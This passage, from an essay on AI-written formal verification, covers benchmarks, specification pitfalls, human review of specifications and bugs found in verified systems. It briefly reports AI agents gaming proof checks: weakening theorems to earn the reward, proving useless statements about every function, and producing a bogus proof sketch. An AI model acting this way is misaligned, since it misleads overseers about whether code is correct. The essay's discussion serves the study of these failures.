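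On larger projects, the published rankings contradict each other. *LoLBench* (2026) gave agents long proposals to carry out in big existing systems, and counted how many of the tests that failed before the change passed after it. *RepoLaunch* (2026) instead found Java the easiest language and Rust the most difficult, and suggested that success may depend on the amount of training data. The averages over *LoLBench*'s 28 agents were:

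| Language | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| C and C++ | 48.5% |
| Rust | 46.3% |
| Python | 31.7% |
| TypeScript | 21.7% |
| Go | 13.5% |
| Java | 6.0% |

Training data cannot explain these figures, since models have seen far more Java than Rust. The two benchmarks drew their tasks from different projects, and a hard project in one language is weak evidence about the language itself. The software used to run the model also affects the results. With the same model, Opus 5, Claude Code fully completed 32% of *LoLBench*'s Python tasks, while a rival program, OpenCode, fully completed 8%.

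Models can even do best in a less common language. Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, by the creator of Elixir, cites a Tencent study of 20 languages in which models did best in Elixir. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems and 74.9% of those in C#, its next-best language. The article's author has an interest in promoting Elixir, the models are old, and Elixir could have ranked first because its problems were easier. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more training data means better code.

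*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) found lower scores in OCaml than other studies had reported for Python and Java. It also graded code quality and set harder, multi-part problems, so the comparison is only rough. Overall, a model seems to need some extra tokens and retries to write in a strict language with a reasonable amount of existing code, such as Rust. A new language is riskier, although AILANG went from far behind Python to slightly ahead as its designer revised it.

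### Why success rates for verified code run from 18% to 96%

Writing a proof is harder than satisfying a type checker, and if a model cannot finish the proof, the owner gets nothing. Several benchmarks measure how often models succeed, but their tasks differ widely.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications in Dafny, Verus or Lean and asked for a program with a proof. For most tasks, the models had five attempts and saw the checker's errors between attempts. *CLEVER* (2025) starts from a description in English. The model has to write its own specification in Lean, prove it equivalent to a reference specification, write the program and prove that the program meets the reference. In 2025, no model completed all four steps for more than one of the 161 problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*,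 tried again with full coding agents, which can look up theorems and test each step of a proof.

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) had agents turn Python programs into Lean programs with theorems and proofs. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) asked a model to translate ten short Python functions for Why3, an older verifier, with up to ten rounds of repair. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) set the narrowest task. It supplied 159 Rust programs, automatically translated into Lean, with human-written specifications, so the agents only had to find the proofs.

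| Test | Supplied to the model | Best model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, Dafny | Specification | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Verus | Specification | GPT-5 | 30.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Lean | Specification | GPT-5 | 17.9% |
| Sosso and colleagues, by *CLEVER*'s own rule | English description | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.6% |
| Sosso and colleagues, allowing for faults in *CLEVER* | English description | Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.2% |
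| Miranda and colleagues | Python program | GPT-5.4 | 0.29 out of 1 |
| Danial and Khan | Python function | Claude Sonnet 4 | All but 1 of 10 |
| Li and Wang | Program and specification | Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.0% |

Bursuc and colleagues also give higher figures, counting a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it: 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean. They think Verus was harder than Dafny partly because Verus programs must handle integer overflow. They attribute the Lean result to training that concentrated on mathematics and to a set-up that showed the models what remained to be proved only five times. The comparison is also rough because software translated many of the specifications between languages. In a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

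The two figures for *CLEVER* come from the same agent. It succeeded on 59 problems under the benchmark's rule. Sosso and colleagues then examined the failures and found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, a finding the *CLEVER* team accepted. Four more problems were impossible as set, two of them because they depended on open conjectures in mathematics. If the agent's own specification counts whenever it is a reasonable reading of the English, the agent succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems. That figure is somewhat generous, because agents judged which readings were reasonable and the researchers then inspected those judgments. On the 78 problems with sound references, GPT-5.4 proved 72 programs correct against the references (92.3%), a result that does not depend on judging which readings are reasonable.

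The score in *VeriBench* is low mainly because of how Miranda and colleagues calculate it. It is

$$\sqrt[3]{c \cdot p \cdot e},$$

where $c$ is the share of files that compile, $p$ is the share of the agent's theorems that it proved, and $e$ is how closely those theorems match a curator's, as rated by another model. For GPT-5.4 these were 1.00, 0.237 and 0.102. An agent that proved every theorem it stated but kept the same $e$ would still score only 0.47. On average, 43% of the theorems in the reference files had no complete proof either. Even so, the agent left three quarters of its own theorems unproved after an hour, which is a real weakness.

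Danial and Khan's model failed on bubble sort, and about half of its errors came from unfamiliarity with Why3's libraries. Its successes may not show much, because the model wrote its own specifications and switched to the simplest ones when it failed with a harder one.

All of these models except Opus 5.5 are well behind today's best, and even Opus 5.5 is no longer the strongest public model. Li and Wang's results show how quickly old figures go out of date. With the same limit of 100 tool calls per program, Opus 4.5 proved 6 of the 159 specifications and Opus 5.5 proved 116, including 89% of those for smaller programs and half of those for larger ones. Proofs about loops and recursion took the most work. The models' proofs can miss overflow and rounding errors, because the translation often replaces machine numbers with ideal ones.

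Agents have done better still on individual steps of a large proof. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 proved every lemma again, 79% of them at the first attempt. The agent had no access to the internet or the deleted proofs, although the model may have seen Iris in training. Kan and colleagues also gave it 72 lemmas that had no proof in Lean yet, and it proved them all. In both cases, people had already done a large part of the work by choosing the definitions and breaking the problem into lemmas, which no one had done for the agents in *VeriBench*.

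### What proof attempts found in Monad

If testing and careful reading found nearly every error, a proof would add little, even if it took little effort to produce. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, reports a relevant comparison from 2026.

Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before running them. When they accept a transaction, they check that the sender can pay the fee against a balance that is three blocks old, and the sender may have spent the money since. If the sender can't pay when the transaction runs, the program aborts and the chain can halt. The designers therefore hold back 10 units of each user's currency for fees. Category Labs set out to prove in Rocq that every accepted transaction can pay its fee, and later to prove that some of the C++ code matches the design. It also gave the faulty documents and code to Claude Opus 4.8 for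 review.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.8's review | How it first came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The design checked only the sender's balance | Missed it | Attempt to prove the design |
| The design applied a user's new reserve at the wrong time | Found it | Attempt to prove the design |
| The C++ code relied on a balance that another transaction could change | Missed it | Crash on a test network |
| The C++ code read past the end of one array into the next | Missed it | Proof about the code |

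In the first case, Bob could send a transaction that emptied Alice's account, and the program would check only Bob's balance. Claude missed this but found a different fault in the same document, which people had also found by reading it.

Claude missed the third fault in repeated reviews of the code. When Category Labs supplied a formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, Claude produced a bogus one. It found the bug only when asked for a counterexample to the specification. Having a precise specification to check against helped expose the bug, even without a finished proof. A property-based test might have used the same specification, but it would have had to produce one of the particular transaction overlaps that triggered the bug.

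The array error is harder for tests to catch. Reading past one array into its neighbour is undefined behaviour in C++, even if the two are adjacent in memory. In a small example from Category Labs, GCC compiled the same kind of mistake without a warning, and the optimised program returned 123 for a value that was 0 in memory. Tests will all pass on a build where the compiler happens to do what the programmer meant. Safe Rust would not have allowed the error, so choosing C++ for its familiarity has a drawback here.

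Category Labs also repeats an argument that reviewers have probably not found most bugs in well-tested software. It uses the method biologists use to estimate the number of frogs in a pond, which is to catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked frogs are in a second catch. If one review finds $n_1$ bugs and a second finds $n_2$, with $m$ in common, the total is roughly $n_1 n_2 / m$. If the reviews found 30 and 20 bugs with 3 in common, the estimate would be about 200 bugs, of which 153 are still unknown. The true total is higher if both reviewers tend to find the same easy bugs.

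This is good evidence that attempting a proof can find faults that a capable model misses when it reads the code. It is weaker evidence that proofs work better than testing, because Category Labs did not compare its proofs with a serious effort at fuzzing or property-based testing, and it says that testing might have found the first fault. The number of trials was also small. Models are also getting better at finding faults by reading. In March, Opus 4.6 found the second fault only when it tried to write a proof, but by June Opus 4.8 found it in an ordinary review.

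### What a proof costs now

The seL4 team's 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C come to about half a working day per line. Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on its proof that accepted transactions can pay their fees, and would not be surprised if current agents cut that to less than one person-week. In Kan and colleagues' experiment, the agent averaged 321 seconds per lemma, or about 380 hours for the whole core of Iris. A single lemma of this kind can take experts hours or days. The researchers used a flat-rate subscription, so the agent's hours can't be converted into a price.

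Machine-written proofs are getting cheaper and failing less often. Li and Wang's run with Opus 5.5 cost about 40% as much as the one with Opus 4.5 and proved 19 times as many specifications. The cost still depends heavily on what someone wants to prove, since the theorems about 123 compiled libraries took about 180 million lines of Rocq.

Category Labs also finds that agents often need days to complete a proof, with little supervision. They may spend those days trying to prove something false, then find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. So the company now writes the specification, asks for counterexamples, fixes the design and asks again before requesting a proof. Keles recommends nearly the same process, but with a random generator instead of a model searching for the failing input.

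Checking a finished proof takes much less work than finding one, thousands of times less for Necula and Lee's packet filters. Tests also require ongoing work, because developers have to rerun them after each change, and fuzzing can continue indefinitely.

Keeping proofs up to date as the code changes is a bigger burden. If an agent completely rewrites `unpack`, the archive program's property test will still work unchanged. A theorem can stay the same too, but someone usually has to repair its proof. Category Labs proved that an earlier version of Monad's central function gives the same result when it runs transactions in parallel as when it runs them one at a time. That proof used simplified code and doesn't cover any changes since February 2025. The company is updating it, but for now the running code has no such guarantee. The agents that keep making lean-zip faster repair its proofs as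 they go, so a project can avoid this delay if it has proofs from the start and a small, stable specification.

Cost therefore separates the views much less than it did even a year ago. It is no longer a good reason to leave a component like `decompress` unproved, because what `decompress` does is easy to state, rarely changes and matters to many programs. Cost is still a good reason to rely on tests for a user interface that changes every week, or for anything that lacks a good mathematical model. The extra minute of computing time that strict types might take shouldn't decide the matter.

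The easiest course for the website's owner is to write down the requirement that unpacking must leave every file outside the folder unchanged, and test it on thousands of hostile archives the same afternoon. An agent can then look for counterexamples and, if the site is important enough, later try to prove that the program meets the requirement. For the proof, someone would also have to review a model of the disk. Testing and proof both start from the written requirement, so a person has to get it right.

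## Whether people can tell that a specification is right

With a proof, people don't have to read the code, but someone still has to read the specification. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, thinks this is an excellent trade. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages that hardly anyone could check line by line, but the theorem fits on one line. If the proof is written in Lean, Lean's kernel checks it, and a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the theorem. Miranda concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

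Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, are less confident about the human's part. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification, and welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs. But no proof checker can determine whether a formal model matches the real program, or whether a theorem expresses what people want. Tolmach and Klaus think AI is unlikely to get either right on its own.

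Keles adds that when researchers announced that they had verified the compiler CompCert or the operating-system kernel seL4, people used to trust that the theorem was worth proving. The researchers' reputation depended on it, peer reviewers had examined it, and other teams later built on the result. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and most of it gets no such scrutiny.

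Miranda is right that specifications are much shorter than proofs. Even the Signal theorems needed far fewer lines of specification than of proof. But Fermat's theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers, which every mathematician defines the same way. The theorem that the archive program leaves outside files alone depends on a definition of `inside` and a model of a disk that someone wrote specially for it, and a mistake in either would be easy to overlook.

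### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers. The agent writes one and proves that it meets this Dafny specification:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
```

The last line means that no number in the result is larger than a later one, which is a correct definition of a sorted list. But a function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also meets the specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Readers easily miss this because they know what sorting is and assume that the result contains the original numbers.

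An obvious repair is to require the result to be as long as the input, but then the function may return a row of zeros. Adding that both lists must contain the same values rules out the zeros and still lets the function change how often each value occurs. For the input `[2, 1, 2]`:

| The result must | A wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|
| be in order | `[]` |
| also have the same length as the input | `[0, 0, 0]` |
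| also contain the same values as the input | `[1, 1, 2]` |
| also contain each value equally often | none |

Dafny can express the last condition as `multiset(r) == multiset(a)`. This condition makes the two before it unnecessary, and every list of numbers now has exactly one correct result. If the function sorts records instead, such as uploads by date, two records with the same date could still come out in either order, and somebody has to decide whether that matters.

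Experts can mistake a weak specification for a strong one too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It required the result to contain only elements that are in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty list satisfies it for any inputs. Changing `==>` ("if in the result, then in both lists") to `<==>` ("in the result if and only if in both lists") fixes it. An automatic check found the fault. In the same collection, it found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with copy-and-paste errors.

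### Vacuous, weak and over-fitted specifications

A *weak* specification is one that wrong programs can also meet, like the first version for `Sort`. lean-zip's main theorem is weak. If `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, decompressing the compressed data would still give back the original, so the theorem doesn't ensure that the files get smaller or follow the zlib format. Similarly, an unpacker that does nothing meets a specification that only requires files outside the folder to stay unchanged. Weak statements are still useful, and several together can make a strong specification, but they are dangerous when a reader mistakes one for the whole specification.

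A *vacuous* specification has conditions that nothing satisfies. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. Cornish and colleagues gave one such model a deliberately false step, that if $3^x = 5$ then $3^{x+2} = 51$. (The right answer is $9 \times 5 = 45$.) The model's translation amounted to

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{N}:\; 3^x = 5 \;\Rightarrow\; 3^{x+2} = 51.$$

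The model had declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The same can happen with software. Suppose a theorem about `unpack` assumes that the archive has at least one entry and is shorter than 30 bytes. No such archive exists, because the header of a .zip entry alone takes 30 bytes. An agent could therefore prove that `unpack` never overwrites the login page even if it always does.

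An *over-fitted* specification repeats what the code happens to do. For the original three-line unpacker, an agent might specify that the program writes each entry's data to `folder + "/" + entry.name`. This is true for every archive and easy to prove, but the login page is still at risk because the specification has the same fault as the code. The specification is also too strict, since a safe unpacker that rejects names containing `..` would not meet it.

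GitHub Next calls it *vibe verification* when a model proves only weak statements about its own code. Tolmach and Klaus point out that if an agent's reward depends on finishing the proof, it does better by weakening the statement than by finding the bug.

Even without a bad incentive, models often get the meaning of a specification wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean but translated only 60.5% faithfully. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, also finds that translations from English into formal languages usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning.

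### Proofs about a copy of the program

Even when a specification is good, the proof can be about a different program from the one that runs. This risk depends partly on the programming language. A Verus proof is about the Rust code itself, lean-zip is written in Lean, the same language as its proofs, and Anthropic's no-crash theorems are about compiled libraries. For a program in Python, TypeScript or C, an agent will often write a second version in Lean, or in TLA+, a language for modelling designs, and prove theorems about that version instead of the original.

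Making a formal copy of a program and proving theorems about it is a good way to find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests with fixes. But the theorems are about the copy, which may leave out an error that the real program has to handle.

Tolmach and Klaus describe how far a specification can differ from the code it is supposed to model. The SysMoBench team asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of part of Etcd, a database that keeps several computers in agreement by a method called Raft. Claude returned more or less the specification printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A specification of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes in the record, whereas the real code overwrites them. Across the leading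 language models, specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

A translation program, rather than a language model, can produce the copy. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used two such translators, Aeneas and Hax, on cryptographic code. When a translator makes a mistake, its developers can correct the faulty rule, which fixes every translation that used it, whereas a language model's errors have to be found and fixed each time. However, other researchers had found that Hax's output differs from the original for certain Rust patterns, so the team kept to simple functions for which Hax was reliable. When a translator could not handle a function, one of the team's workarounds was to rewrite the function in a form it could handle, which again introduces a hand-made copy.

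The largest project of this kind is a Lean copy of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Opus 5.5 agents copy CPython's functions line by line, including the error messages. An agent ran each copy and the original on at least 50,000 tricky inputs, and any difference meant the copy was wrong. The agent then stated and proved a theorem about the copy, and another agent looked for faults in the result.

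At first Andrews and Zhang told the agents to prove at least one thing about every function, and the agents did. In a separate review of part of this work, fewer than half of the functions passed, and in one file only 21% did. The proofs were valid, but many of the theorems were useless. One theorem was that any number a certain function returns is non-negative, which is also true of a function that always crashes.

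From then on, the reviewing agent checked whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy each theorem. In the file that implements Python's types, it accepted none of 142 functions in its first review and 135 in its fifth. By November 2026 the project had 4,071 accepted functions, about 16% of CPython, and had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reported bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

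Some theorems passed the tests and the proof checker and were still false of real Python. For example, the copy of a fast routine for writing JSON, a common data format, assumed the computer never runs out of memory. To catch such errors, the project also runs every accepted statement against the real program. If a statement is wrong, the project withdraws everything that relied on it. The number of accepted functions in Python's `enum` library fell from 35 of 39 to 29 over four reviews, then rose to 37.

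The project is good evidence that careful formalisation finds bugs, but it is less encouraging as a model for human oversight because it contains 18,898 theorems and lemmas. A person needn't read the lemmas, but even one theorem for each accepted function would leave over 4,000 statements to read. In this project, an agent judged the specifications by asking a question that people had chosen.

Lahiri suggests reducing what reviewers have to read by using invariants for whole modules. An invariant is a condition that always holds for a module's data, such as the rule that the unused bits of a bitset are always zero. A good one can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. A reviewer reads it once, and every function in the module has to preserve it.

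### How well trained people read formal statements

The best study of readers is *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), which looks at linear temporal logic, a small language for statements about time. Engineers use it to check designs and to plan robots' movements. Its main words are "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The study began after two of the researchers heard a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake, which neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

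They asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The students had taken a course that taught the logic, and the researchers worked mainly in formal methods and AI.

| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
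| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Many of the errors concerned what happens if something never occurs. "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but half of the 2021 students thought it allowed red to stay on forever. Other errors came from assuming an "always" that wasn't there. The formula `R => X(X(X(R)))` means that if the red light is on at the start, it is also on three steps later, but many people thought this rule applied at every moment.

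These rates are probably higher than they would be for typical formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had caused disagreement in an earlier round. But each formula was only one line long. A reader with an independent 15% chance of misreading each line would have about a 20% chance ($0.85^{10}$) of reading ten lines without a mistake. The results do support one part of Miranda's case. Both students and researchers made about half as many mistakes when reading as when writing, so it makes sense to let an AI draft a specification and a person check it.

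Specifications in Lean or Dafny usually describe inputs and outputs, so they avoid the difficulties with time. There is little direct evidence on how well people read them. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students who had been trained in ACSL, a notation for specifying C programs, rated specifications from one to five. They rated SpecSyn's AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. The AI's specifications may have been just as good, or the students may not have been able to tell the difference. Nobody planted faults to test whether the students would find them, and the expert label "strong" on Lahiri's example shows that a high rating can be wrong.

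*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned direct test, which has no results yet. Software engineers and language models will read five specifications, each written in both Lean and a second formal language. The engineers will be new to both languages, which should help to separate how readable a language is from how familiar it is.

### Confirming intent through examples

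People may be better at checking examples than formulas. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of TiCoder with 15 programmers. The tool shows users possible tests. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the elements two lists share. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It might then show the user a test in which the lists `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` should give `[2, 2]`. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep duplicates.

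TiCoder chooses the question that would tell it most. If $p$ candidates pass a test and $f$ fail it, the test's score is

$$\frac{\min(p, f)}{\max(p, f)},$$

which is highest when the test splits the candidates in half. Five such questions would be enough to get from 32 candidates to one. The user can also answer that the question makes no sense, as with the square root of −4. The tests the user approves stay with the program and can catch later changes that break it.

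According to Lahiri, who worked on both papers, programmers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also found the work less tiring. In a larger trial with simulated users, the first suggestions from four models were correct about 46 percentage points more often after up to five questions. Unlike real people, the simulated users always answered correctly. The tasks were also short functions whose results anyone can work out by hand, and the models were much weaker than today's.

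TiCoder's questions come from disagreements among the candidates, so they are unlikely to reveal an error that all the candidates share. If every candidate unpacker would overwrite the website's login page, TiCoder would give a test containing `../../site/login.php` the lowest possible score, so someone who already knows about that trick would have to add the test.

### Ways to check a specification

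Examples can test a specification before there is any code. Lahiri's method needs pairs of an input and its correct output. The specification should accept each pair, but reject the input paired with a slightly changed output. The first version for `Sort` correctly accepts the input `[3, 1, 2]` with the output `[1, 2, 3]`, but it also accepts the shortened output `[1, 2]`, which reveals the missing condition. A specification that is too strict will reject some of the correct pairs. How much the method finds depends on the examples and on whether the changes resemble mistakes that people and models make.

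Once there is a proof, a tester can put a fault into the program and see whether the proof still goes through. This automates the CPython reviewer's question. It exposes weak specifications, especially vacuous ones that rest on an impossible assumption, because every broken program passes them. A failed proof doesn't show that the specification rules out the fault, since proofs often break after harmless changes. The agent should therefore try to repair the proof for the faulty program. If it succeeds, the specification allows the fault, unless the change made no real difference.

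Another method replaces the logical conditions with a slow, simple program and requires the real program to give the same results. For sorting, the simple program could repeatedly take the smallest number left. A programmer can run this program, and can read it without knowing formal logic. It also determines the whole result, so no condition gets left out. Klaus and colleagues specified their simpler targets this way, with short functions on ordinary whole numbers.

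Their main worked example, which has a looser specification, is a function that decides how much a cryptographic protocol shrinks its data in each round. An AI prover showed that the result never exceeds either of two limits. Both limits are necessary for the protocol to be sound, but a function that always returned zero would also stay within them.

A simple program can still be wrong. If the reference for `unpack` joins the folder and the name as the original loop did, the proof will show that both versions overwrite the same login page. The reference should come from the users' requirements or a published format, and whoever writes the reference should not see the code.

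For people who don't read logic, a model can translate the specification back into English. The model should not know what the user originally asked for, or it may describe the request instead of the formula. The translation can reveal a missing condition, for instance if the description of `Sort` never mentions the original numbers. But English can be ambiguous. Some of the people Greenman and colleagues tested might have translated the formula as "Red is on until Green is on", which leaves open whether green ever has to come on. A model can also judge the specification directly, but in a study of AI-written Verus specifications that Tolmach and Klaus cite, model judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

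Two writers can also specify the same request separately, and a prover can try to show that their specifications are equivalent. If they aren't, the prover may find an input on which they differ, and a person can decide which is right. Comparing specifications is useful even for published ones. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark when they looked into an agent's failures on it. The writers need to be independent, however, and two copies of one model may well misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

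Two careful authors could easily disagree about how the archive program should handle an archive that contains a holiday photo and a file called `../a`. One might require the program to refuse the whole archive, and the other might require it to skip the bad entry and keep the photo. Both specifications protect the rest of the website, and no proof can show which one the owner wants. The owner can settle it by answering a question about that one archive.

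## Where verified software has still failed

Researchers finished the first large verified systems in the 2000s, and others have since attacked, fuzzed and audited several of them. The proved code has held up very well. Nearly all the faults were in things the researchers had assumed without proof.

### seL4, CompCert and HACL*

The seL4 proof shows that the operating-system kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what a more abstract description of the kernel allows. The seL4 team spent about 11 of its 20 person-years on the proof and the rest on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Gerwin Klein and his colleagues on the team reported in 2009 that testing had found 16 defects in the C code and that the proof work then found another 144.

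The team also published the proof's assumptions, which were that the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. A later proof about the compiled program removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The hardware assumption failed in 2018, when researchers published Meltdown, an attack that let ordinary programs read an operating-system kernel's memory on many Intel processors. These processors run some instructions before checking whether the program may run them, and the instructions leave traces in the processor's caches. The processor model used in seL4's proofs did not include these traces, so the theorems remained true even though real machines could leak data. The developers had to change how seL4 arranges memory on those processors.

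CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues verified in Rocq. Its main theorem is that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program's definition allows. By 2009 the project had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines, three quarters of them proofs. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Keles cites this testing and mentions two bugs in CompCert, but *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 11, out of more than 325 across 11 compilers.

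CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the C code, had bugs, though its verified optimisation passes had none, as Gopinathan notes. Yang's team also found a fault in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field for a distance in memory, but the description didn't limit the distance, so CompCert produced instructions with values such as −44,432, which don't fit. The assembler rejected them, so nobody could have run the faulty code. Leroy then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang's team spent about six years of processor time looking for programs that the new version compiled wrongly, and found none.

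HACL* is a cryptographic library written in F*. In 2017, a tool translated its roughly 23,000 lines of F* into about 7,000 lines of C. Its proofs show that the code is memory-safe, that it computes what the specification requires, and that no branch or memory address depends on a secret. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, says that verified cryptography of this kind took dedicated teams several years, and that Firefox, the Linux kernel and WireGuard, a program for private network connections, all use HACL* code. These projects don't need to adopt F* because they receive ordinary C. But an ordinary compiler then translates that C and may add branches that the C didn't have, so the running time could leak part of a key despite the proof.

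### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems, which keep several computers in agreement even if some of them crash or the network loses messages. They read the code, ran tests and built a fuzzer that duplicated messages and made disk operations fail.

All three systems were research prototypes with a *shim*, a thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. The sizes include proofs:

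| System | Size | Specification bugs | Proof-tool bugs | Shim bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 lines of Dafny and C# | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 54,000 lines of Rocq and OCaml | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 20,000 lines of Rocq and OCaml | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Verdi's proof took a lot of work. Course slides from the University of Washington put the implementation at about 1,000 lines and two main parts of the proof at 35,000. The proof did not cover the shim, where most of the bugs were simple. One piece of code treated every network read as a whole request, so a request that arrived in two parts crashed the server. Another separated commands with line breaks but did not check for line breaks inside a client's text, so a client could insert extra commands. A third erased the old backup of the system's data before the new one was on disk, so a crash in between lost the data.

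One of Verdi's crashes happened in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each entry that another computer has missed. When a computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the stack, the memory set aside for unfinished function calls. The function was correct, but the proof assumed unlimited memory.

IronFleet had no shim bugs and the least unverified code of the three. But its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the code that ignores repeated requests, and the altered program still verified. If a bank had been running the altered program, a network fault that duplicated a request to withdraw 50 could have withdrawn 100. The developers replied that they knew about this and did not consider it a bug, since they had never meant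 to specify that property.

IronFleet's worst fault was in the program that ran the verifier on each file. When the solver crashed, Dafny printed a line reporting no errors, followed by a line about the crash. The program read only the first line. The copy of the solver that came with IronFleet crashed every time because it had the wrong libraries. As a result, every file passed, even one that asserted something false.

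None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. These rules are notoriously hard to get right, and in one year users of four widely known unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs. The comparison is rough, since those systems are larger and have far more users to find bugs. But Fonseca and colleagues give a good reason to expect fewer bugs in verified code. It can violate its intended behaviour only if someone makes a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the proof tool, whereas a single mistake is enough in the shim.

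### lean-zip under attack

In April 2026, Gopinathan had Claude attack lean-zip over a weekend. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code had proofs and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the library 105,823,818 times, and wrote 48 malicious files based on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs cover.

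A 156-byte archive can trigger both bugs. lean-zip's archive reader requested as much memory as an entry's header declared, without checking whether the file was long enough. If the declared size was several exabytes, the program ran out of memory and crashed. The `unzip` program checks the length first.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$, because it needs 24 for its own records. If the header declares the largest possible length, $2^{64} - 1$, the sum is

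$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) = 2^{64} + 23.$$

The Lean 4 runtime computed an allocation size too large for a 64-bit number, so the value wrapped around to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read the file into them without a useful limit, which overwrote adjacent memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this fault, which could affect any Lean program that let an untrusted user choose the length of a read.

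The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but it is only partly due to the theorems. Lean is memory-safe apart from its runtime and any C code, so even the unproved archive reader had no memory faults of its own. Fuzzing also reveals little about whether the library restores files correctly, so the proof is still the evidence for that.

### Correct proofs of wrong programs in SPARK

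SPARK is a subset of the language Ada for software that must not fail. Its verifier, GNATprove, breaks the question of whether a program is correct into many small logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to SMT solvers. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 write a collection of security software in SPARK, including encryption, several network protocols and a messaging client. Agents wrote all but 1,800 of its 77,700 lines, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations.

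Three parts of the collection took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable work by hand. The estimate rests on one comparison, in which a junior developer needed six weeks for a module that took six hours to supervise.

For most of the collection, GNATprove proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array. It proved that the code computes the right result only for some simpler parts, including the AES cipher. Two serious defects were in modules without that stronger proof:

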